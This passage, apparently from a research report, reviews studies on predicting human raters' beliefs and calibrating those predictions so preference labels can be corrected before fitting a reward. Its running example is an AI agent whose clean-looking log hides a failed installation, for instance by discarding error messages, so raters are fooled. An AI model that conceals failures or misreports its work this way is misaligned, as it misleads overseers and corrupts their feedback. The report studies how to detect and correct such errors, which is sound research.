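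The models were still too rational. In a vaccine scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse, the five models with reported figures each refused less than 10% of the time. Another task tests whether suggesting a number first influences the answer to how many African countries there are. Three of the models gave the correct figure, 54, at least 93% of the time.

More encouragingly, when Zhang and Ma predicted answers to a personality test, a selection of the most relevant facts about a person worked nearly as well as all the facts they had, and clearly better than demographics. This suggests replacing the 500-question survey with a few pointed questions for raters, such as whether they know what it means to discard error messages and how often they expect an AI system to fail without reporting it.

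Zhang and Ma also tried correcting the predictions with real answers from part of the sample. Adjusting each question's average removed most of the overall error but barely changed the correlations across people.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel in which the same households have answered surveys for years. They built personas from answers given before 2023 and tested them on later answers by the same people, using 500 people for each of two prediction tasks. The most detailed personas contained background facts, a written summary of past answers, and the past answers most similar to the new questions.

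On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 gave exactly the person's answer 47.8% of the time with no personal information, 50.7% with background facts, 52.1% with the summary as well and 53.1% with the similar past answers added. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 53.6%. So years of survey history added 2.4 points to GPT-5.4's score with background facts alone. The personas were much better at reproducing the spread of the whole group's answers. On a distance measure where 0 is a perfect match, the error fell from 0.530 to 0.306.

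Jia and colleagues found that personas worked best for people with common answer patterns and for questions on which people hardly differ. This is a problem here because developers most want to identify raters who noticed something the others missed, or the reverse.

### Learning from a rater's past labels

Developers can show the model a rater's past annotations instead of describing the rater. Leonardelli and colleagues' contest tested this in the task where teams predicted particular annotators' labels. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won overall.

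Their prompt begins with a description of the task and any available demographic facts about the annotator. It then lists randomly chosen texts that the annotator has already labeled, each with its label and any reason the annotator wrote. The prompt has room for about 16 examples in the irony dataset and about 30 in the others. The new text comes last, and the model, a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, gives a probability for every possible label.

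Before using the prompt, Sorensen and Choi trained the model in two stages. They trained it first on over 40 datasets in which people's answers vary or the right answer is uncertain, and then on the contest data, with each training text containing labels from only one annotator. The model therefore learned to infer an annotator's tendencies from a few examples, as well as how annotators usually label irony.

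They also ran the trained system with only one example from each annotator. This run is a more informative comparison than the official baseline because it shows how much of the success came from information about the annotator.

| Dataset | Annotators | Most frequent label | Winning system, one example | Winning system, full prompt | Best system in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.305 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
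| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.185 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.362 | 0.216 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.345 | 0.321 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

Lower scores are better on all four tasks. The irony and inference scores are the share of predictions that were wrong, with each possible inference label counted as a separate yes-or-no decision. The sarcasm and paraphrase scores are the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale.

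On irony labels from 506 annotators, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent label. This is a small gain of 27 correct predictions per thousand, 16 of which come from the additional examples. The paraphrase results are far more impressive. Raters score each pair of questions from −5 to 5, and the winning system was off by about 1.2 points on average with the full prompt and 2.2 with a single example.

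Removing the demographics made almost no difference. The error on irony rose from 28.9% to 29.5%, and the other three scores didn't change significantly. This makes sense if age and nationality are only weak evidence of how someone will label a text, and a dozen labels by the same person are much stronger evidence. The example labels also have to be in the prompt. In the paraphrase dataset, the model got a code identifying each annotator and had trained on hundreds of that annotator's labels, but its error still nearly doubled when the prompt contained only one of those labels.

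*twinhter at LeWiDi-2025* (Nguyen and Dang, 2025) reports the lowest scores on paraphrase and inference, 0.080 and 0.124, from a small model trained on pairs of a text and an annotator. Annotators in these two datasets explained every label in a sentence, and the model's input includes the annotator's explanation for the very item it has to predict. The paper describes no step that removes the explanations from the test items. A reason like "The companies are different" nearly reveals the rating, so the two scores probably measure how well a model can infer a label from the reason for it. The winning system's 0.119 and 0.270, and the runner-up's 0.228 on inference, better indicate how well a model can predict a label from the annotator's earlier behavior. Both datasets also had only 50 test items.

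If that reading is right, one sentence from the rater about the episode may be more useful to developers than everything else they could know about the rater. But a developer who has that sentence is measuring the rater's belief and hardly needs to predict it.

### Habits

These systems can learn how an annotator uses the rating scale. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, describe the runner-up, which gave GPT-4o ten earlier labels by the same person. They noticed that one of the four paraphrase annotators rated many unrelated pairs of questions 0, where the others would choose a negative number. The models reproduced this habit for that annotator and never predicted a 0 for two others who rarely used it.

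That is good label prediction and reflects knowledge about the annotator, but it is little evidence of what the annotator thought the two questions meant. All four annotators may have agreed completely that the questions were unrelated but used the scale differently.

The same thing could happen with preference data. Suppose a rater has picked the episode with the shorter log in 34 out of 40 comparisons. A model given those labels can predict with about 85% confidence that the rater will pick the shorter log next time, and usually be right. The rater may believe that short logs mean fewer problems, or may just dislike reading long ones. The prediction is equally good in both cases, but only the first involves a belief to correct.

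So far, annotators' reasons have barely improved predictions of individual labels, though they might be expected to separate the two cases. When Ignatev and colleagues added the annotators' explanations to the earlier examples, GPT-4o's error on inference fell from about 0.25 to 0.23, while Llama 3.1's rose slightly. The explanations helped their contest entry more when it predicted the distribution of the four annotators' labels. A record of past labels already captures a rater's habits, so reasons add little to a label prediction. They could still help predict beliefs, which nobody in the contest attempted.

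The models also tended to predict that annotators agreed when they didn't. In one exchange, someone recalls when a person could live for a day on a few small coins, and the reply is "How old are you?" The models treated the reply as a plain question, but more than half of the annotators called it ironic. A model would make the same error on an episode that it treats as straightforward but the raters do not.

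Studies of story characters show a similar gap between predicting beliefs and predicting behavior. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) presents a system that infers characters' beliefs as hidden variables, without being given the correct beliefs in training. It often matched or beat other methods at predicting characters' actions, but was less consistently the best at predicting their beliefs. The test was about as favorable as possible, since the stories involved only a few possible beliefs and a single step.

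### Raters the model has not seen before

Every annotator in the contest's test data also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues list this as a limitation, which is important for developers because they hire new raters all the time.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested both situations in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text is, using five datasets with about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 annotators. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifying number, or both.

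When the test used new texts labeled by familiar annotators, demographics helped a little and the annotator's number helped much more. Adding demographics to the number made no further difference. With unfamiliar annotators, neither really helped. The number couldn't help because the model had never seen it. But if the model had learned how, say, older women tend to judge politeness, that should have improved its predictions for older women who weren't in the training data, and it didn't.

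Orlikowski and colleagues tested what the model had learned from demographics by comparing annotators who had a unique combination of traits with those who shared theirs with many others. Nearly all of the improvement was for the unique annotators. If only one annotator is a Hispanic man in his sixties with a doctorate, his description identifies him, and the model can associate his labeling habits with it. The gains were small and inconsistent for annotators with common profiles, whose descriptions could only help the model if it had learned something about the group.

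Developers who see that adding demographics improves their predictions should therefore check whether it still helps with new raters. A prompt with a rater's past labels is more likely to work for new raters, since it can in principle take examples from anyone. Sorensen and Choi name this as an advantage of their system, but they could not test it in the contest. A new rater would also have to label a dozen or more episodes to provide the examples.

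### Turning labels into rules

A list of probabilities doesn't explain why a rater chose a label. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to recover the rater's reasons from labels alone. They list things a text might contain, such as a mention of a weapon, and have a model mark which appear in each text. A program then fits a short set of rules to each rater's labels, for instance that a text is unsafe if it mentions both a drug and a dose.

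As a check, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted rules correctly reflected the difference. On new texts, the rules matched five language models' labels 71% to 83% of the time. Most of the accuracy figures come from language models acting as annotators, so they don't show how well the method predicts human labels.

Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to human labels of 350 conversations between users and a chatbot. The annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's replies. The rules fitted to some annotators' labels depended on what the user had written, which suggests that these annotators had judged the whole conversation. This study comes closer than the other label studies to recovering a rater's mistaken belief, although the belief is about the task and not about what happened in an episode.

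Even here, an annotator who understood the instructions perfectly might have given these labels because they thought a friendly reply to a hateful user was unsafe in itself. Other annotators objected when the chatbot merely changed the subject, and Oesterling and colleagues treat that as a reasonable reading of a vague policy rather than a mistake.

The fitted rules don't include that distinction. Someone has to decide what counts as a misunderstanding, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone isn't enough to determine this.

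### Predicting a person's beliefs directly

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for predicting a person's beliefs. A chatbot interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance cameras or zoning and followed up on the reasons they gave. Participants also rated their views and reasons in a questionnaire. After quality checks, 54 people remained.

In the first task, a model reads part of a person's interview and infers a belief the person stated elsewhere. For example, one participant said that people will oppose a surveillance system they can't trust, and the model has to infer whether this participant thinks more accurate technology would raise or lower support for cameras. In the second task, the model predicts how new information, such as a rule that footage is kept for only two days, would change a person's view.

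Li and colleagues retested some participants two weeks later to find out how well anyone could predict their answers. The 13 who passed the checks reproduced their own answers 85% of the time on the first task and 86% on the second. The best models came within seven to nine points of that on the first task, which is a good result and much better than the twins' record would suggest.

GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on whether the interview was about the same topic as the question. It scored 75% with the person's interview on that topic and 59% with only their interview on another topic. Guessing would score 50% on questions with two possible answers, such as the camera question. The model seems to have drawn on related things the person had said, and to have learned very little about how that person thinks in general.

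Predicting changes was harder. GPT-4o scored 63% within a topic and 45% across topics, even though the scoring accepted answers that were off by one point on a five-point scale or two on a ten-point scale. A longer interview made practically no difference to these predictions but may have helped somewhat with the first task.

Predicting a rater's belief about an episode is more like the second task. The rater starts with some expectations, reads a log that nobody has discussed with them, and comes to a conclusion. An interview about AI systems could reveal those expectations, and HugAgent gives some reason to think that a model could use such an interview. But the conclusion also depends on how this rater responds to new evidence, which the models predicted badly. The participants were also imagining how they would react to a hypothetical policy, whereas a rater reads an actual log and may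 overlook much of it.

The most promising design would combine HugAgent's target with the winning contest prompt. The prompt would contain past episodes and, instead of the rater's labels, what the rater said had happened in them, such as "thinks the installation worked, 80% sure". Some people say 80% about everything, so the rater's average past answer should be one of the baselines. If 20 raters each reported beliefs about the same 40 episodes, 30 reports per rater could go into the prompt, about as many as in most of the contest datasets. The remaining ten per rater would give 200 predictions to score. Leaving some raters out of any training would show whether the method works for newly hired raters.

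## Whether the stated probabilities can be trusted

Correcting the raters' labels requires a probability, because a predictor that outputs only its best guess about the clean log would give "thinks the installation worked" for most or all of the ten raters. Suppose that each rater is certain one way or the other, that 80% of them think the installation worked, and that they value a working installation at 1, a hidden failure at −1 and a reference episode at 0. They will prefer the clean log to the reference about 64% of the time. A program can recover the value of 1 from those choices if it is given the 80% figure, but it will estimate 0.57 if it has only the best guess and so treats every rater as convinced that the installation worked.

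The estimate also depends on the language model's probability being right. If the correct probability is 80% but the model outputs 95%, the estimate is 0.64. If it outputs 65%, the estimate is 3.2.

### Three ways to get a probability

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. If the prompt allows only "yes" or "no", developers can read off the probabilities of those two tokens and rescale them to add up to 100%. They can also ask the model to write a number, such as "80%". Or they can ask the same yes-or-no question many times, with some randomness in how tokens are picked, and count how often the model answers "yes".

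Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so the first method can't be used with them. Counting answers across repeated samples is slow and imprecise. With ten samples from a model that answers yes 80% of the time, the share of yes answers has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

For models trained as assistants, the evidence favors asking the model to state a proportion over sampling its answer repeatedly. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared stated proportions with ten repeated samples in 120 matched tests of predicting how a group of annotators had split over a text. The stated proportion was closer to the real split in 92.5% of tests on randomly chosen items and in 98.3% of tests on items that had divided the annotators.

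Part of the reason is that the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that correctly expects 60% of people to choose "yes" can answer "yes" in every sample, which makes the estimate 100%. A stated probability can be wrong in the same way. A model may say 100% because it is sure, correctly, that most raters were fooled, even though 40% were not. So the prompt has to ask for the chance that this rater thought the installation worked, not for a guess and the model's confidence in it.

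### Likes and dislikes on a news site

Token probabilities can still be good estimates of a model's confidence after it is trained on the task. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) used two small open models, Ministral 3 3B and 8B, to predict whether a particular user of the Luxembourgish news site RTL.lu would like or dislike a comment. The prompt contained between 3 and 72 of the user's earlier votes. They tested the models on 13,759 votes by 783 users, before and after fine-tuning them on other users' votes.

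| Predictor | Correct | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.064 | 0.248 |
| 3B model, as released | 49.1% | 0.165 | 0.281 |
| 3B model, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.009 | 0.188 |
| 8B model, as released | 53.6% | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| 8B model, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.006 | 0.162 |

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted predictions into ten bands by confidence. They took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each band, then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions.

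As released, the 8B model was 75% confident on average when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was worse than that of always answering 50%. The larger model was also more overconfident than the smaller one. The baseline of past likes is weak too, since 61% of all votes in the data are likes and always predicting 61% would give a Brier score of about 0.238. The fine-tuned models clearly beat that score.

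Fine-tuning also improved how well the 8B model distinguished likes from dislikes. The chance that it gave a randomly chosen liked comment a higher probability than a disliked one rose from 59% to 83%. Simple rescaling might have fixed the calibration error without fine-tuning, but it couldn't have produced this improvement, because it leaves the predictions in the same order.

None of the test users appeared in the training data, which is encouraging for developers who hire new raters. However, the fine-tuning used 57,185 votes from 3,247 people on the same site. Raters would have to spend time reporting each belief, whereas votes accumulate without that extra work. A vote is also a label, so the result doesn't show whether the user had understood the comment.

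### Questions that divide people

Overconfidence does the most harm on logs that raters disagree about, and the usual ways of improving a model can make its predictions worse on those logs. Ni and colleagues used five datasets, on hate speech, emotions and which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. They compared ordinary chat models with versions trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, mainly DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives. On items where at least a third of annotators had rejected the majority label, the reasoning-trained versions came closer to the real split in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Making them reason for longer didn't reliably help. Results were mixed on randomly chosen items.

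Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since telling the ordinary chat models to think step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons on items that divided raters. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning-trained model focused on the labeling guidelines and predicted as if everyone would apply them the same way. A model that did this with an episode log would infer a conclusion from the log and predict that every rater would reach it.

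Neither kind of model did well on the divided items. Always predicting an even split would be off by at most 17 points, and the models' average error was larger than that on every dataset and with every style of prompt. Nothing in the input indicated that the researchers had picked these items because raters disagreed on them, but the errors show how strongly the models' predictions favor one side.

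*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) traced part of this to instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The benchmark tests how well a model predicts the distribution of a group's answers, using 20 datasets of human answers that range from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than assuming all options are equally popular, and 100 means they were perfect. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

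Across 13 pairs of raw and tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as answers became more evenly spread, and tuning made predictions worse beyond a point equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. If the pattern carries over, tuning should still help a little when eight of ten raters accept a log, and hurt when raters split six to four. Some of the difference between raw and tuned models may come from how their predictions were collected. Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the raw models and stated numbers from the tuned ones, because they found that each kind does best that way.

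All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better. But more reasoning effort barely changed the scores. Scores fell when the prompt described a narrower group, by 1.2 points for gender and 9.9 for religious practice, and an individual rater is a much narrower target than either.

### Right on average and wrong for both raters

A model can be perfectly calibrated across all raters but miscalibrated for each one. Suppose two raters each read 100 clean logs, and for each log the model predicts an 80% chance that the rater thinks the installation worked. The trusting rater thinks so 96 times and the suspicious one 64 times. That is 160 out of 200, or 80%, so the overall calibration error is zero. But the model's predictions are 16 points too low for the trusting rater and 16 points too high for the suspicious one.

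Checking calibration separately for each rater would expose this error, but it can miss a similar one between kinds of log. Suppose one rater accepts every clean installation log and 60% of clean data-analysis logs, while the other accepts 60% of the installation logs and every data-analysis log. If both raters read the same number of logs, half of each kind, a constant prediction of 80% is calibrated for each rater and for each kind of log, yet it is always 20 points away from the rater's actual acceptance rate for that kind.

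In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026), men and women called texts ironic about equally often, but the majority of men and the majority of women disagreed on 26% of the texts. Calibrating a shared model improved its Brier score from 0.283 to 0.212 for men and from 0.318 to 0.249 for women. A gap between the groups remained because the model makes one prediction per text, which can't match both groups when they disagree.

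Adding randomness to simulated people can also make the totals look right while making the individuals less realistic. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, had language models answer political surveys in the role of Americans described to them, then adjusted the answers to match the real totals within each party. Real respondents switched sides on 8.1% of questions when asked again ten days later. Simulated respondents based on the model Qwen switched on 15% to 18% when the personas were varied by the usual methods.

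Developers should report calibration separately for each rater and each kind of episode. In medical imaging, *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) already reports calibration error and Brier score for each person who marked the scans.

### Correcting the numbers with real answers

Developers who have asked some raters what they believed can use the answers to adjust the model's other predictions. The closest test of this is in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024), where language models read conversations and predicted how strongly a participant held a belief or feeling, such as liking the other person. The raw predictions had nearly five times the squared error of always predicting the average. A straight-line correction fitted to 100 real answers removed this excess error, but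 the corrected predictions explained only 1.5% of the variation in people's answers on average, and 7.5% at best. For one of the datasets, people made the same predictions, and theirs explained 2.7%, also after correction.

Correction can therefore fix the scale of the predictions without adding information about the person. The method for correcting digital twins in *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) likewise requires twins that already carry some information about the respondents.

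The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every prediction by the same number $T$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability and $p'$ the corrected one. A $T$ above 1 pulls predictions toward 50%.

For example, suppose developers collect 100 yes-or-no beliefs. The model predicted a 95% chance of yes on 60 of them, and 48 raters (80%) said yes. It predicted 5% on the other 40, and 8 raters (20%) said yes. The log-odds of 95% are 2.94 and those of 80% are 1.39, so $T$ is 2.94 / 1.39, or about 2.12. Dividing the log-odds by this $T$ also turns 5% into 20%, 99% into 90% and 70% into 60%. The Brier score on these 100 answers improves from 0.18 to 0.16.

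Correcting a model's probabilities can make them much more accurate. Bisharat and colleagues also predicted how five annotators had rated the severity of abusive Instagram comments. Temperature scaling cut the Brier score from 0.294 to 0.182, about halfway to the best possible score of 0.069. A correction with 12 adjustable numbers cut it to 0.144. Retraining the model on the annotators' full range of answers and then applying the same correction lowered it only slightly further, to 0.137. On two other datasets, the 12-number correction was no better than temperature scaling.

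The calibration fit should use each rater's own answer rather than the majority answer. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), the temperature that best matched the spread of human labels was 1.3 to 3.5 times as high as the one fitted to a single label per item.

Temperature scaling leaves 50% at 50%, so it can't help if raters are more trusting than the model expects. Platt scaling can correct this because it adds a constant to the log-odds. On a graded scale, temperature scaling can also shift the average. If a model puts 10%, 30% and 60% on confidence levels 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, a temperature of 2 lowers the average from 4.5 to about 4.3. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) adds a second adjustment that spreads the answers out but restores the average. This adjustment has no effect on yes-or-no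 beliefs, because their average determines the whole distribution.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher prediction should never mean a lower chance of yes. Say the model predicted 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for ten raters each, and 5, 8, 6 and 9 of them said yes. The middle two groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them into 14 out of 20. The corrected predictions are 50%, 70%, 70% and 90%. This method can correct almost any pattern of error, but with few answers it also fits chance variation in them.

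None of these methods distinguishes trusting raters from suspicious ones. Partial pooling does, by combining each rater's own record with the average across all raters. Suppose that raters on average accept 80% of clean logs, and that individual rates vary around this with a standard deviation of 10 points. In the usual model, this is equivalent to giving every rater 15 imaginary answers to start with, 12 of them yes. A rater who has accepted 5 of 10 clean logs then gets an estimate of (12 + 5) / (15 + 10), or 68%. If the raw prediction for this rater were 95%, temperature scaling would lower it to 80%, and pooling would lower it further to 68%. If the rater had instead accepted 30 of 60 clean logs, the pooled estimate would be 56%.

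Partial pooling is a standard statistical method, but it seems to be untested on raters' beliefs about AI episodes. It might help, since Sicilia and Alikhani found that rescaling improved the human predictions too. They suggest that people differ in how strongly they express the same belief.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that more yes answers than predicted can mean that the model's predictions are too low or that an annotator tends to say yes, so correcting the predictions toward the recorded answers can make them less accurate about the truth. If the question format pushes raters' reports toward 50%, as in Zihlmann's experiment, every method above will reproduce that shift.

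### When to abstain

Developers can also have the predictor abstain on some labels, meaning that they don't use its output for them. Leaving those labels uncorrected keeps the errors of ordinary fitting. Asking the rater about them is better, and if that isn't possible, developers can drop them.

The reason to abstain is that a prediction may be wrong. A prediction near 50% isn't in itself a reason, since half of the raters may really doubt that log. A single model's confidence is only a partial guide to whether its prediction is wrong. In the Instagram study, the model made 1.9 times as many errors on comments that divided the annotators, but its uncertainty identified those comments barely better than chance. Its confidence was still useful for choosing which comments to give to a person. When a person took the 30% it was least confident about, 77% of the model's remaining labels matched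 the majority, and ranking comments by the annotators' true disagreement did no better.

Comparing several models' predictions may help show which ones are unreliable. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three doctoral students classify 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies. The models disagreed mostly on texts that the students also disagreed on, and the paper proposes sending such texts to people for review. Developers could similarly ask a rater what they believed when three models give widely different probabilities, such as 90%, 60% and 45%.

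Agreement between models does not guarantee that their predictions are correct. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) cites a comparison of six models in which agreement concealed errors that they shared. For example, all six might predict that a rater was suspicious because a log contains `2>/dev/null`, even if the rater never suspected anything. Developers would also have to question raters about some of the cases on which the models agree.

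### How many answers each method needs

Simple methods can correct a model's stated probabilities with few labeled items. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), temperature scaling reached the calibration target with 10 labeled items per type of decision, Platt scaling with 20 and isotonic regression with 80. Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling from 40 items on, and with 320 items its error was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling.

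Fitting a correction to very few examples can make a model's probabilities less accurate. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026), Platt-style and isotonic corrections both slightly increased the error when fitted to 50 examples, but reduced it when fitted to 100. Adding examples can continue to help well beyond that point. For an image classifier in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), the calibration error after temperature scaling was 0.024 with 250 examples and 0.011 with 5,000.

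About 100 elicited beliefs seem a sensible minimum for temperature scaling, and a few hundred for isotonic regression. These beliefs can come from different raters and episodes. In the Instagram study, one label per comment worked almost as well as five for fitting the 12-number correction, because the fit pools thousands of comments.

Learning about individual raters takes far more answers than estimating the shared corrections. In the pooling example, a rater's own record gets half the weight after 15 answers. Without pooling, measuring one rater's acceptance rate to within 10 points takes about 60 answers on the same kind of log. The direct test proposed earlier, with 800 beliefs from 20 raters and 40 episodes, would provide more than enough data for the shared corrections. But if the episodes were split evenly into four kinds, each rater would give only ten answers per kind, and the standard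 error of the rater's acceptance rate for each kind would be about 13 points.

Developers also need different answers for prompting the model, fitting the correction, and checking it. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* reports that the strongest models improve substantially when the prompt contains real answers from the same survey, so some of the elicited beliefs belong in the prompt.

### When the system changes

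A correction fitted to one batch of episodes may not suit the next. Suppose raters accept 80% of the logs to which the model gives a 95% chance of acceptance, so developers lower the prediction for such logs to 80%. The system then improves, raters come to trust it, and they accept 92% of such logs. The corrected prediction is now off by 12 points, while the original would be off by 3.

There is little evidence on whether a correction fitted in one setting works in another. Abels and colleagues fitted their temperature to all but one question of an international survey and applied it to the remaining question, where it brought the spread of simulated answers much closer to the real one. Schwager and colleagues showed that calibration can extend to new users of the same site, but left other kinds of data as an open problem. A correction tuned on one language model can also be wrong for another.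 Bang and colleagues tuned a setting on Qwen that made simulated respondents about as consistent as real ones. With the same setting, respondents simulated by Google's Gemma reached 124% of the human level of consistency.

Developers would need to keep asking raters what they believed throughout training. With 100 answers about similar logs from each new batch, the measured acceptance rate has a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a change from 80% to 92%. Developers should choose those logs at random, because they would learn little about the labels the predictor corrects from a sample of cases on which it abstained.

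## Ways to use predicted beliefs when fitting a reward

Suppose a rater preferred an episode with a clean log, and a language model predicts that the rater wrongly believed the installation had worked. Developers can keep the label, drop it, give it less weight, treat it as a judgment of the episode the rater believed had happened, or ask the rater to label the episode again with more evidence. Dropping labels and giving them less weight are the easiest to add to existing training, but neither trains the reward to penalize hidden failures.

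### Dropping labels

In the installation example, a working installation was worth 1, a hidden failure −1 and a reference episode 0. A rater who was 90% sure of success preferred the episode with the clean log about 69% of the time. Suppose such raters compare the reference episode with each of 100 episodes that have clean logs, and that the installation failed silently in 30 of those 100.

A program now compares the predicted beliefs with a record of what happened and flags labels that probably rest on a mistake. It flags 21 of the 30 failures (70%) and 14 of the 70 successes (20%). All 100 logs look the same, so the program's ability to tell failures from successes must come from the record and not from the belief predictions.

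Dropping the flagged labels leaves 9 failures among 65 episodes, so the share of hidden failures falls from 30% to 14%. But the raters preferred the clean log 69% of the time whether or not the installation had failed, and this also holds for the remaining labels. Ordinary fitting gives a hidden failure a return of 0.8 both before and after the developers drop the flagged labels.

A perfect filter would remove all 30 failures, leaving no labels on hidden failures, so the reward's score for them would depend on how it generalizes. If it has learned from other comparisons to score visible failures low, it may score hidden ones low too, which is the best argument for dropping labels. It may instead score a hidden failure like the successes that have the same clean log, and the nine failures that an imperfect filter misses make this more likely.

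Dropping labels from raters who are predicted to have held a false belief also discards good labels. A rater who wrongly thinks the installation worked may still be right to prefer that episode to one in which the agent deleted the user's files.

### Giving labels less weight

For weighted fitting, developers multiply each label's term in the usual sum by a weight $w_i$:

$$L(G) = -\sum_i w_i \,\log \sigma\big(G(s_i^{+}) - G(s_i^{-})\big).$$

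Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $s_i^{+}$ is the episode the rater preferred and $s_i^{-}$ is the other one. A weight of 1 keeps the label and a weight of 0 drops it. One simple choice of weight is 1 minus the predicted chance that the label is based on a mistake. In the example, halving the weight of the flagged labels lowers the hidden failures' share of the total weight to 24% and again leaves their return at 0.8.

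Other methods allow for labels that point the wrong way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that assumes every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. If $\ell$ is the loss for the recorded label and $\ell'$ the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 10\%$ this equals $1.125\,\ell - 0.125\,\ell'$. At 50% the denominator is zero, because labels reversed half the time contain no information. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each comparison its own probability of reversal, and developers could base that probability on a predicted belief.

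However, a mistaken belief doesn't simply reverse a label. In the robot-hand example, a grasp was worth 2, a visible touch 0.5 and hovering 0. A rater prefers the hovering clip to the touching clip 82% of the time if they are certain it shows a grasp, and 38% if they know the truth. Reversing the mistaken labels would turn 82% into 18%. The fitted reward would then put hovering 1.5 below touching, when the true difference is 0.5.

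Some methods estimate the weights from the labels themselves, without predicting any beliefs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a reliability from 1 (trusted) through ½ (uninformative) to 0 (reversed). The method first fits a model to all the labels, then repeatedly lowers the reliability of labels that the model clearly contradicts and refits the model. The win rate of a language model fine-tuned this way did not fall as the share of reversed labels grew from 10% to 30%.

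That approach suits scattered errors, but it can go wrong when most raters make the same mistake. If eight of ten raters think a failed installation worked, the fitted model will match their labels. The program will then treat those eight as reliable and give less weight to the two who suspected a failure, or even reverse their labels. Luo and colleagues' theorems assume that the initial fit already points in the right direction, which may not hold when raters share a mistake.

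Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how accurately the program can tell from a single label whether that label was reversed. Even if the program were given the true difference in return $d$ between two episodes, and a reversed label were as likely as a correct one, it would be wrong about whether a label was reversed with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3. A good belief predictor could help because it uses information that isn't in the label.

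### Whose preferences count

Reweighting labels also changes how much influence each rater has. Suppose two groups of raters each give 100 labels on whether a long report of a run is better than a short one. The long report gets 70 labels in group A and 20 in group B, so it loses overall with 90 of 200. A predictor then flags 10% of group A's labels and 50% of group B's, regardless of which report the rater chose. If developers drop the flagged labels, the long report has 63 of 90 in group A and 10 of 50 in group B. It now wins with 52% because group B lost more of its labels.

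Some groups could easily be flagged more than others. Belief predictions may be less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, as digital twins were for these groups. Accurate flags can also fall unequally. If people who rarely read logs miss more hidden failures, they lose influence over every question in the data, including the ones they were not mistaken about. With the method of Luo and colleagues, a group that sincerely disagrees with the majority risks having its labels down-weighted because they conflict with the fitted model.

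Developers can restore the balance by giving the remaining labels more weight. If each remaining label has a weight of 10/9 in group A and 2 in group B, the short report wins again with 55%. This works if, within each group, the flags are unrelated to what people chose. Weighting by rater instead of by group avoids defining groups, but one or two labels may then have to represent all the labels from a heavily flagged rater.

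### Fitting to the episode the rater believed in

Belief-aware fitting keeps every label and changes what the program takes it to be about. It turns the choice formula of Lang and colleagues into a loss, with a separate belief $B_i$ for the rater who gave label $i$:

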